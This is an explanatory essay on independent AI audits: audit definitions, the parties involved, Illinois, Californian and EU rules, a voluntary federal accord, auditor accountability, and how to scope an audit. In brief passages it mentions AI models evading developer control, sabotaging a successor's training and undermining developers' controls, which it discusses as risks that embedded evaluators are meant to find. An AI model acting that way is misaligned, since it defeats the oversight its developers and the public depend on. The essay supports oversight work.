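# Independent third-party AI audits: how they are run, why firms pay for them, and what ethics boards cannot do

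## What an AI audit is and who takes part

In an independent AI audit, an outside party examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against written requirements and reports the result to people who will act on it. The practice is modelled on the financial audit, in which an outside firm checks a company's accounts for investors who cannot check them themselves. AI auditing is much younger, and people in the field still use the word "audit" for several activities that accountants would not call audits.

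An employer that buys software to rank job applicants may have nobody on staff who can test the vendor's claim that it is fair. The vendor is not a neutral judge of its own product, so someone else has to check. The answer can matter a great deal. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), more than 15,000 people have joined an age discrimination claim over hiring software from Workday, which counts more than 11,500 organisations as users. Workday told the court in November 2026 that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also said that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. The discrimination claims are still unproven. But if Workday's description is right, there is no single answer to whether the software is fair. An employer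 would need to know whether a particular feature is fair under its own settings and for the people who apply to it.

### What separates an audit from other checks

*Audit*, from the European Union Agency for Railways, uses the international standard wording to define an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging how far something fulfils the audit criteria. Auditors must not be responsible for what they examine.

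Criteria are the written requirements, and they must be definite enough for an outsider to apply. *Taxonomy* (Carrier and Brown, 2021) uses staff training as an example. If all employees must complete a certain curriculum, an auditor can establish whether they did. The company can choose whether to teach it online or in a classroom. "The software is fair" cannot serve as a criterion until someone decides how to measure fairness and what result counts as a failure.

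An audit needs stated criteria, independence from the organisation it examines, and a conclusion that other people can rely on. Most related activities lack at least one of these.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Counting how often a hiring tool rejects older applicants is an evaluation. The count becomes audit evidence once there is a criterion for how much more often the tool may reject older applicants than younger ones.

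Red teaming is a structured attempt to find flaws in a system, usually by attacking it as a hostile user would. Some of it is deliberately open-ended. A speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* describes early red teaming as letting varied participants search freely for problems that nobody had listed. This is an advantage over a checklist, but it also means that finding nothing does not show that the system meets any particular requirement.

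Certification means issuing a certificate stating that a particular system, process or organisation met the criteria at a given time. An audit does not have to end in certification.

An internal audit function checks a company's governance, risk management and controls from inside the company and reports directly to the board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out that it can offer deeper and more continuous access than most outside reviews. However, it serves the board first, and a customer has no particular reason to trust it.

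An ethics board advises a company on ethical questions but usually cannot make it follow the advice. On the podcast Pondering AI, Ryan Carrier, founder of the audit charity ForHumanity, compared ethics board members to a therapist who works with the organisation in confidence. Confidential advice may well improve a decision, but it gives outsiders nothing to rely on.

Sources disagree on what counts as an audit. The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) counts internal audits as "first-party", a customer's audit of its supplier as "second-party", and certification and statutory audits as "third-party". The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, reserves "audit" for independent evaluations against transparent criteria. Carrier and Brown set a stricter standard, requiring certified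 practitioners, a report written for the public, and liability for the auditor. By that standard, they judged in 2021 that most services examining AI systems were at best assessments or consulting, even if they were sold as audits.

Carrier and Brown also separate audit from assurance. Assurance ordinarily means the justified confidence that an audit gives to the people who rely on it, but they also use the word for a service that is less strict than an audit and uses guidelines instead of rules with a yes-or-no answer. ForHumanity's own scheme allows no partial compliance. Its *Independent Audit of AI Systems* argues that an auditor who is liable for the result will presume failure when a criterion is ambiguous. Other designers prefer grades. The prototype in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a "maturity matrix", which rates both the process of building a system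 and the quality of the outcome, and a report template with room for recommendations. A grade gives more information than a pass, but it is also easier to dispute.

### Three parties instead of two

Unlike a consultant, who works for a client, an auditor examines an organisation's system or practices for somebody else. The organisation is called the auditee, and the relying party is the customer, regulator, investor, insurer or member of the public who acts on the auditor's conclusion. Accountants have long worked under this three-party arrangement. *Three-party relationship*, from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, lists it as one of the five elements an engagement must have under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work.

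In the hiring case, the vendor is the auditee. The employer is a relying party, and so are the applicants, who did not choose the software. But if the audit covers how the employer configures and uses the tool, the employer is an auditee too.

The relationship also does not determine who hires the auditor. ICAEW explains that under the standard, the auditee, the users, or occasionally both may do so. A vendor could commission one audit for all its customers, or a large employer could send its own auditor to a vendor that has agreed to cooperate. In either case, the auditor needs some idea of who will read the report. If the users are unknown at the start, the accountant should accept the job only if a typical user can be identified, because otherwise the accountant cannot tell whether the criteria suit the purpose. This matters for AI audits because an employer mostly wants to know about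 legal exposure, while an applicant wants to know whether the tool will treat people like them properly. Criteria that serve the employer may not serve the applicant.

ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) has the fullest list of roles in an AI audit. It distinguishes the auditor from the consultant who prepares a company for an audit. The other four roles are the auditee, the body that writes the criteria, the accreditation service that checks the auditors, and the government or regulator.

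| | Auditor | Consultant before an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Three-party: with the auditee, on behalf of the public or other intended users | Two-party: with the client alone |
| Help with fixing problems | None; the result is compliant or non-compliant | Yes, throughout the work |
| Certified practitioners | Required | Depends on local rules |
| Official accreditation | Required | Depends on local rules |
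| Who sees the result | The public, as far as local rules provide | The client |
| Liability for a false claim of compliance | Yes | No |

One firm may sell both services, but not to the same client, since it would then be auditing its own advice.

"Three-party contract" is a loose phrase, because the public signs nothing. Liability and disclosure tie the auditor to the public in this scheme. Without those two rows of the table, the auditor would differ from a consultant only in not giving advice. The rule against feedback is more open to dispute. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to include recommendations for repair. They would also give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors before the conclusion is final, with safeguards against pressure to change the conclusion.

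ForHumanity has given itself one of the six roles. It writes the criteria, trains and examines individual auditors for a fee, and licenses the criteria to firms that want to sell audits or preparation for them. It is a non-profit, and it submits its criteria to governments that wish to approve them. Still, it argues for a system in which auditors would need ForHumanity.

### Where the idea came from

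Carrier founded ForHumanity in 2016, after 25 years in finance that ended when a hedge fund that used AI to manage money closed. Speaking on Pondering AI, he contrasted finance, where everything happens in the context of risk management, with a technology industry that moved fast and broke things. The charity says it first wrote about "independent audit of AI systems" in 2017. It planned to copy the system that makes company accounts believable, in which outside auditors apply public rules and a regulator backs both the rules and the auditors.

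*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) brought the proposal to a wider academic audience. Its twenty authors, including Carrier, came from universities, NASA, the reinsurer Swiss Re and elsewhere. Both lead authors disclosed that they were ForHumanity fellows, so the paper develops the charity's idea more than it offers a second opinion on it. Falco and colleagues were responding to a glut of ethical principles for AI. A survey had found 84 sets, 73 of which mentioned transparency, and they thought such lists gave little practical help to anyone building or running a system. They offered three principles meant to be specific enough to enforce.

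The first is prospective risk assessment. Before a system goes into use, its developer and operator list the risks to everyone who might use it or be affected by it, and say what they have done about each one. Existing safety standards rank risks by probability and severity, and that ranking helps determine how much human oversight a system needs. Developers often cannot list every situation an automated system will meet, so formal proofs of safety cover only well-understood features, and developers have to use stress tests to check much of the rest. If the system keeps learning, they need to revisit the assessment as its assumptions go out of date. Falco and colleagues also wanted feedback from users, which they acknowledged was not existing practice.

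The second is an audit trail of the system's operation, like a flight data recorder's, detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct a failure afterwards. What to record varies by industry: a medical device would log every keypress with a time stamp, along with its sensor readings, while trading systems already record each trade. Investigators also have to interview witnesses and interpret what they find. The Workday case shows why an audit trail matters. To belong to the age discrimination group, Bot Mutiny reports, a person must show that they were "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened", and Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored them. A complete record of what the software did with each application would do much to settle that dispute.

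The third principle is that a system must follow the rules of each jurisdiction, which means sector as well as place. A robot in an assisted-living home, for example, has to meet both the city's privacy requirements and the health sector's regulations. Somebody must find out which rules apply, adapt the system to them and keep evidence of having done so. Falco and colleagues proposed a national oversight board for each industry, with local chapters where needed, to handle doubtful cases. They accepted that this would increase the number of regulators.

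The auditee does all three tasks, assessing, logging and adapting, and the audit is the auditor's check of that work against yes-or-no rules. To make companies submit to audits, Falco and colleagues suggested that insurers could refuse cover without risk assessments and logs, courts could treat an audit as part of reasonable care, and government agencies could offer tax incentives or impose fines. They reported no trial of this proposal. They also concentrated on life-critical uses such as transport and health care and set social justice aside, so applying the principles to a hiring tool extends them beyond their original scope, though not unreasonably.

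Falco and colleagues were confident in financial auditing as a model for AI audits because, they wrote, people trust independently audited accounts outside cases of fraud such as Enron. Brundage and colleagues were warier, and cited the "rubber stamping" by financial auditors before the 2008 crisis. A more basic difficulty is that financial auditors had accounting rules to apply, while Falco and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet written the "building code" they wanted for automated systems.

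### What the auditor examines

The target of evaluation, meaning the exact thing an audit covers, can be a single system, a management process or a whole developer.

The obvious choice for the employer with the hiring tool is to audit that single system. The auditor examines what the software does with its particular data and settings, at whichever stages of its life the audit covers. The audit also covers some aspects of the wider organisation, because some of ForHumanity's requirements concern management across the entire company and apply however narrow the audit is.

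When auditing a management process, the auditor checks whether the company has sound procedures for handling its AI systems and follows them. These procedures cover who approves a new tool, who investigates complaints and what happens after a failure. ISO allows the audit criteria to come from a published standard, the law or the company's own policies. Such an audit can cover hundreds of systems at once, but it cannot show that any one of them is fair, because a company can follow a sound procedure and still buy a biased tool.

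Audits target the whole company mainly when it is a frontier developer, one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage and colleagues count companies whose systems are no more than a year behind the best on broad tests of ability, and they include companies that significantly extend an existing model. Laws more often use computing power, revenue or spending, which are easier to administer, and each law sets its own threshold. These measures can become outdated. For example, early rules counted the computing power used for a model's initial training, but developers have since relied more on later training and on extra computation while the model is answering.

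The case for auditing the whole company is that some of the danger doesn't come through a product. Thieves can steal a model that the developer has not released, and staff can misuse one internally. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to test one component and draw conclusions about the organisation. The choice of what to audit also affects how long the findings stay valid. Gomez and colleagues, writing about internal audit, rate findings about a model's behaviour as the quickest to become outdated and the most expensive to obtain, because models and the methods of attacking them change fast. Findings about governance stay valid longest and cost least, but they give less information about what the model will do.

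The targets also depend on one another. Many companies build products on a frontier developer's model instead of training their own, and Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has also been audited. If the hiring tool is one of these products, its vendor may be unable to answer some of the auditor's questions even if it opens all its records.

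## Laws that require audits and rules that bind auditors

Few laws require AI companies to undergo outside audits. As of December 2026, the clearest example is an Illinois act that will require audits of the largest frontier developers starting in 2028. New York City requires a bias audit for some hiring tools, but in the European Union the vendor of a hiring tool will normally be able to assess its own product. Rules on who may work as an auditor are newer still. California adopted two such laws in September 2026, and the state agency responsible has until 2028 to start running one and until 2029 to start running the other.

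### Illinois: a yearly audit for the largest developers

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) counts Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to also require an annual outside audit. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (the law firm Cooley, 2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification, because the earlier laws mostly have developers publish their own account of how they manage risk.

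The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places the audit duty on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The operation count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computation a model uses while answering.

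The act addresses catastrophic risks. To qualify, a risk must be that a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. Unfair hiring software would not qualify, even if it rejected many applicants.

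From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework describes the developer's approach to ten matters, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages risk from using its models internally. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor checks compliance with this part of the act.

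So the developer writes many of the criteria for its own audit. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily, and the act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough to prevent a disaster. The audit does make it harder for a developer to secretly break its public promises. A developer that makes a material change to its framework, such as weakening it, must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

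The audit covers only the Illinois act's section on frameworks. The duties to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so they fall outside the audit. Yet a federal law can substitute for the act only if it requires audits of incident reporting too.

The terms for the audit itself are fairly detailed:

- **Timing.** The developer must retain an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The act sets no date for delivering the report.
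- **Access.** The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and removal.
- **Contents.** The report describes whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and recommends improvements where there are some. It also assesses internal controls, gives the audit's methods and the kinds of information reviewed, lists the staff involved and their conflicts of interest, and carries the lead auditor's signature.
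- **Retention.** The developer keeps an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.
- **Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and to the Attorney General.

"Substantially complied" is a softer test than ForHumanity's yes or no, and two auditors could reasonably draw the line in different places.

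The redactions may matter more. A developer can remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe the kind of material it removed and explain why. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer can redact their copy on the same grounds. The act gives officials no clear right to demand an unredacted report, though its drafters expected the state to receive some, since it exempts them from public records requests.

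A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue. An unfavourable audit is not itself a violation, but the Attorney General could use it to decide what to investigate.

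### The White House accord: promises with dates

At the federal level, there is a voluntary accord instead of a law. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it on 29 September 2026, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

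The September text had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

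The order is a little strange, since the auditor can be in place a month before the standards are. An auditor could use that month to learn how the company works or to comment on draft standards, but if it comments, it may later have to audit its own advice. The standards are also internal, so each company will largely decide what it is audited against, as in Illinois.

All of this is voluntary, and as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The list of deadlines also doesn't specify what the auditor may see, who may own a stake in whom, or whether anyone outside the company will read the result. Illinois settles all of these questions, at least on paper.

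Illinois lets a developer comply with a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state act, provided that the federal requirements, including those for audits, are at least substantially equivalent. The accord in its present form appears to fall well short of that standard, but a federal regulation built on it might meet it.

### The European Union: most vendors assess themselves

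The EU's AI Act bases its requirements on what a system is used for, not on the size of the company that built it. Before putting a "high-risk" system on the market, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system's use also determines whether anyone other than the provider takes part in the assessment.

Under the EU AI Act, software for recruiting or ranking job applicants is high-risk, and its provider assesses it itself through a procedure called internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. The same procedure applies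 to high-risk systems in education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration, unless they use biometrics.

On a hiring tool, that mark means that the vendor has examined its own software and accepts legal responsibility for its conclusion. A buyer could easily mistake it for proof that an outsider has examined the software. The mark has some value, because the authorities can demand the documentation and punish a false declaration, but it is not an audit, because no independent party reaches a conclusion.

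The rules are stricter for high-risk biometric systems, such as those for remote identification or emotion recognition. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised European standards or, where these exist, common specifications issued by the Commission. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to carry out conformity assessments. Whether a system gets an outside check can therefore depend on whether a technical standard is available. An AI system built into an already regulated product, such as a medical device, follows the procedure in that product's own law, which often involves a notified body. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties and do not need a conformity assessment for those models.

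The EU AI Act originally set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act's current consolidated text gives the dates that apply. The EU's Digital Services Act is closer to the Illinois act, since it requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines.

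### California: who may call themselves an auditor

California's two laws of 9 September 2026 deal with auditors, while other statutes determine who must be audited. SB 813 creates an official mark of expertise that auditors may seek, and AB 1405 creates a register that some auditors will have to join.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become a designated "independent verification organization", or IVO. Applicants will have to show their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must also decide when to suspend or end a designation, considering factors such as misrepresentation in audit reports, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. After its first year, each IVO reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance.

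The act states that it does not require anyone to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the law as "establishing independent, third-party evaluations" of AI, but also calls the framework voluntary, which is the more exact description.

Earlier drafts gave companies a better reason to volunteer. In one version, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If a certified product injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. Lawmakers dropped this. Under the final text, an audit that follows a standard identified under the act is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm, but it does not decide the case. I expect fewer companies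 to volunteer as a result, but I also see less risk that they will buy audits mainly to protect themselves from liability.

AB 1405 makes registration compulsory, but only for certain audits. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. A voluntary audit of a chatbot's politeness would fall outside the definition.

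To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, the California laws it audits under, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words and its standard operating procedure. In the procedure, the auditor must name the standards it applies and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. Registration requires no examination, and the state must declare prominently that it is not an endorsement.

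Registered auditors must give the auditee a signed report that covers the audit's scope, results and supporting evidence, and suitable remedies for any deficiencies. The report must also disclose what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. Illinois does not expressly require these disclosures. Auditors must keep their records for at least ten years.

The three American laws overlap on independence, but AB 1405 has the most specific rules:

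| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Demonstrated, including experience of engaging experts in frontier model safety | Assessed by the state agency before designation | The assigned team must have the necessary skills |
| Financial ties | Neither party may have a financial interest in the other | Must not affect the auditor's judgement | None that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
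| Payment | Cannot depend on the result | Market rates; cannot depend on the result | Reasonable compensation allowed |
| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | No specific rule | Prohibited |
| Recent employees of the auditee | No specific rule | No specific rule | Barred for 12 months if they had a material role in what the audit covers |
| Sanction against the auditor | None in the act | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |

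An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with an auditee for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids an individual to seek or accept such a job only while taking part in the audit, so an auditor can start work for the auditee as soon as the audit ends.

Licensed accountants must also register, but they satisfy the rules on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards and the report covers the required subject matter. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This arrangement avoids regulating accountants twice, but it relies on standards written for accountants being suitable for examining AI systems.

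Fees could affect which auditors register. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an agency estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If the final version cost $5 million and 100 auditors covered it all, each would pay $50,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could easily afford but a small specialist might not.

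### Holding an auditor to account

Under AB 1405, anyone can report misconduct through the auditor register, and an auditor may not stop its employees from doing so or punish them for it. The main sanction is removal from the register, after notice and a chance to fix the problem, and the act sets no fine of its own.

Accreditation goes further, because someone checks the auditor before anyone complains. The best-developed system for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for the policies, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. A certification body audits a company against that standard. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification body, including what its auditors must know about AI. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United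 Kingdom, assesses the certification body against these requirements and observes some of its audits. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another under international agreements.

A relying party cannot assume that all these checks took place, because a firm can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without accreditation. The accreditation body's public records show whether the firm is accredited and whether its accreditation covers AI management systems. Even an accredited certificate covers how a vendor manages its AI, not the hiring tool itself.

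Liability gives an auditor a financial reason to be careful, but mostly towards the client that signed the contract. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on accounts that an accounting firm certified for a company that proved insolvent. New York's highest court refused to hold the firm liable to the lender for negligence, because that would expose auditors to claims from an indefinite number of people, but it allowed a claim for fraud. Many American courts have since also allowed negligence claims from a limited group of users the auditor knew about. A job applicant who relied on a careless AI audit could have the same difficulty suing the auditor.

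The new statutes do little to change this. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign a certification of the results, but its penalties for false statements and missing audits apply to the developer. AB 1405 requires a signed statement that the auditor followed the act. Neither gives those who rely on a false report a right to sue the auditor, although general fraud laws still apply. ForHumanity's proposal to make auditors liable to the public would need either legislation or contracts written for that purpose.

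Financial auditors are themselves subject to inspection. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. It inspects firms that audit listed companies, reads the files behind their opinions, and can fine or bar them. Smaller American accounting firms commonly undergo peer review, in which another firm examines a sample of their work. Peer review would be cheaper to set up for AI, but in such a small field the reviewer is likely to be a competitor or a former colleague. A public inspector would avoid some of these conflicts of interest, but it would need to hire people who understand the systems.

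The EU comes closest to public oversight of AI assessors. Under the AI Act, national authorities designate and monitor these assessors, called notified bodies, and can suspend or withdraw a designation. Notified bodies must also carry liability insurance, unless their member state assumes the liability or does the assessments itself. These rules don't apply to a vendor that assesses its own hiring tool.

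### Fixed standards or a standing board

Judging an auditor in any of these ways requires knowing what a competent audit looks like. The Illinois act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards". That phrase refers to an established body of rules in American accountancy, but AI auditing has no equivalent. AB 1405 explicitly allows for this gap, requiring widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available."

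Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405, the bill to create a register of auditors, "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging them. Bennett warned that a register without such standards would encourage questionable audits and breed distrust. In reply, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition drew a comparison to audited financial statements and called the bill "a good first step". Both have a point, since buyers cannot tell from a list which auditors are good, but without one the state would have trouble finding out who is doing the work.

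*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that writing more standards could be harmful. AI changes quickly, and a growing number of inconsistent standards that nobody follows would not make it safer. The paper proposes a permanent AI Audit Standards Board that would develop audit methods and keep updating them as the technology and its risks change.

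A fixed standard could do damage. Suppose a standard lists the tests for a chatbot, and the developer then gives the same model the ability to send emails and spend money. An auditor could run every listed test, issue a clean report and miss the new danger. The standard might even protect the auditor, who could show that the work met the accepted requirements.

A board would have to preserve the advantages of stable standards. With stable standards, a buyer can compare two vendors, or the same vendor in two different years. Companies know what to prepare for, and auditors can cite a fixed criterion when a paying client objects to a finding. If the criteria change every few months, a failed audit may reflect the new criteria more than any change in the company.

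The disagreement is partly about which rules to settle now. Rules on conflicts of interest, evidence and record-keeping go out of date slowly, so there is little reason to delay them. The case for a board is strong for tests of what a model can do, which go out of date much faster. The board would still need money and expertise, much of which the audited companies hold, so it would face the same questions about independence as the auditors.

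California nearly created something similar. An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a state commission to publish minimum compliance standards and more advanced safety standards for AI auditors to use, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Lawmakers removed the commission before the final vote. Instead, the Government Operations Agency will convene working groups to help identify standards. These groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must also regularly review its criteria for auditors.

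## Setting the scope and the criteria

AI auditing has few settled standards, so the auditor and the auditee usually have to agree on what the audit will cover and which requirements it will apply. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair, and even careful work within a badly chosen scope can mislead readers about the system.

### Drawing the boundary

Under ForHumanity's rules, the auditee defines the target of evaluation, and its contract with the auditor fixes that definition. The charity's audit manual gives an eight-step example procedure, which each of its certification schemes adapts. The steps mostly follow personal data because the example draws on data protection law.

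Suppose a bank uses software to decide on personal loans. An applicant fills in an online form, and a credit agency supplies the applicant's payment history. A fraud filter rejects suspicious applications, and a model from an outside vendor scores the rest from 0 to 100. The bank approves applicants who score above 70, rejects those below 40 and leaves the others to its staff. It would work through the steps roughly like this:

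1. Name the system and draw a diagram of the personal data that goes in and out. The bank calls the system "LoanScore, version 4" and draws the form, the credit agency, the filter, the model and the decision letter.
2. Mark where the processing begins and ends. Here it begins when the applicant submits the form and ends when the bank sends its decision.
3. List the systems and organisations inside and outside the scope, including the vendor and the credit agency.
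4. Identify the AI component and its place in the diagram, and give a written reason for excluding any neighbouring system.
5. State the purpose of the processing and its legal basis.
6. Describe the data, including sensitive data and possible proxies. A postcode, for example, can reveal a good deal about an applicant's ethnicity.
7. Establish whether European data protection guidelines class the processing as high-risk.
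8. Record where the processing physically takes place and whether personal data goes abroad.

The written reasons for exclusions deserve the closest reading. If the audit is about who gets a loan, the bank could reasonably leave out its debt collection software because it deals only with people who already have loans. Leaving out the fraud filter would be much harder to justify. Suppose 1,000 people over 60 and 1,000 younger people apply, and the filter rejects 300 of the older group and 50 of the younger. The model and the staff then approve 60% of everyone left, or 420 older applicants and 570 younger ones. An audit of those later steps alone would find equal approval rates, although older applicants were 26% less likely to get a loan.

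ForHumanity forbids an audit target that would mislead the people whose data the system uses, or other outsiders. An auditor applying that rule should refuse to describe the target as "the bank's lending decisions" if the fraud filter is out of scope. "Scoring of applications that pass the fraud filter" would be accurate, though many applicants might not notice the difference.

The scope also has to account for the vendor's part of the system. ForHumanity's UK data protection scheme requires a separate certificate for a vendor's AI component. A bank whose vendor refused an audit would have to change vendors or give up its own certificate.

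The boundary also has to include a version and a date. If the bank raises its approval threshold from 70 to 80 a week after the audit, the model is the same but fewer people get loans. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift" and describe three other ways a sound finding about one part of a frontier developer can mislead people about the whole. The auditor may examine the best-behaved product and miss an internal model with wider permissions. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, for instance when a developer connects a chat model to software tools. A developer can also protect its public service well while leaving the servers that store the model exposed.

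### What an auditor can check at each stage

A system's life runs from design through development, deployment and monitoring to retirement. The table follows the bank's model through these stages.

| Stage | What the auditor looks at | Evidence that should exist | What the auditor may be unable to check after starting at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | What the model is meant to predict, whom it could harm, and which alternatives the bank considered | Dated risk assessment, minutes of the decision, comments from people outside the team | Whether the risk assessment influenced the design or came afterwards |
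| Development | Training data, choice of variables, test results and the response to bad ones | Data records, saved versions of the model, logs of failed as well as successful tests | How unsaved versions behaved, and which unfavourable tests staff discarded |
| Deployment | Whether the live model and thresholds match the tested ones, and whether staff can overrule a score | Release approval, version numbers, settings, staff instructions | Little, if the auditor is present at launch |
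| Monitoring | Changes in applicants and approval rates, complaints, overruled scores | Decision logs, incident records, history of changes | Whether performance has slipped, if nobody saved the results from before launch |
| Retirement | Who switches the model off, what replaces it, and what happens to its data | Shutdown plan, deletion records, an archive for disputed decisions | Whether the bank can explain old decisions, if it never recorded the reasons for them |

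An auditor who arrives at launch can still ask for earlier records, but it is hard to tell whether a risk assessment guided the design or was written later for the audit. Emails and file histories help, but nobody can test a version of the model that the developer has overwritten.

This matters more for frontier developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises giving outsiders only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. For example, a model could sabotage the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, which tests of the model cannot reveal. Elsewhere, Apollo proposes that outsiders examine the later phase of training,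 including intermediate versions of the model, the signals used to reward it and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it intends to carry out such assessments, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who does the work.

Some developers have begun to let assessors in earlier. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot, announced in November 2026, in which six Apollo staff are to spend four months inside OpenAI. This is a step towards their becoming embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. They will cover training, evaluations and internal use, but only to find out whether models try to undermine their developer's controls. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a somewhat wider minimum scope: how the developer monitors AI agents working inside the company,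 those agents' security controls and permissions, and whether the model is aligned.

### Yes-or-no requirements

ForHumanity's criteria come in three forms, and an auditee satisfies each differently. A "shall" is compulsory. If a criterion says the bank "shall compare approval rates by age", the bank cannot be certified without making that comparison. A "should" is a recommendation. The bank can satisfy it by following it or by documenting that it has accepted the risk of not doing so and why that risk is tolerable. A "may" leaves the choice to the bank, which must record what it chose and the arguments on each side. The choice can lead to further requirements.

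For each criterion, ForHumanity also specifies the type of evidence: a contract, correspondence, an internal log or database, a procedure manual, a public document, or physical testing. The auditor may substitute another type only if it gives at least as much assurance. A general policy does not prove that staff follow a procedure, and a list of risks is not enough unless the auditee has acted on it.

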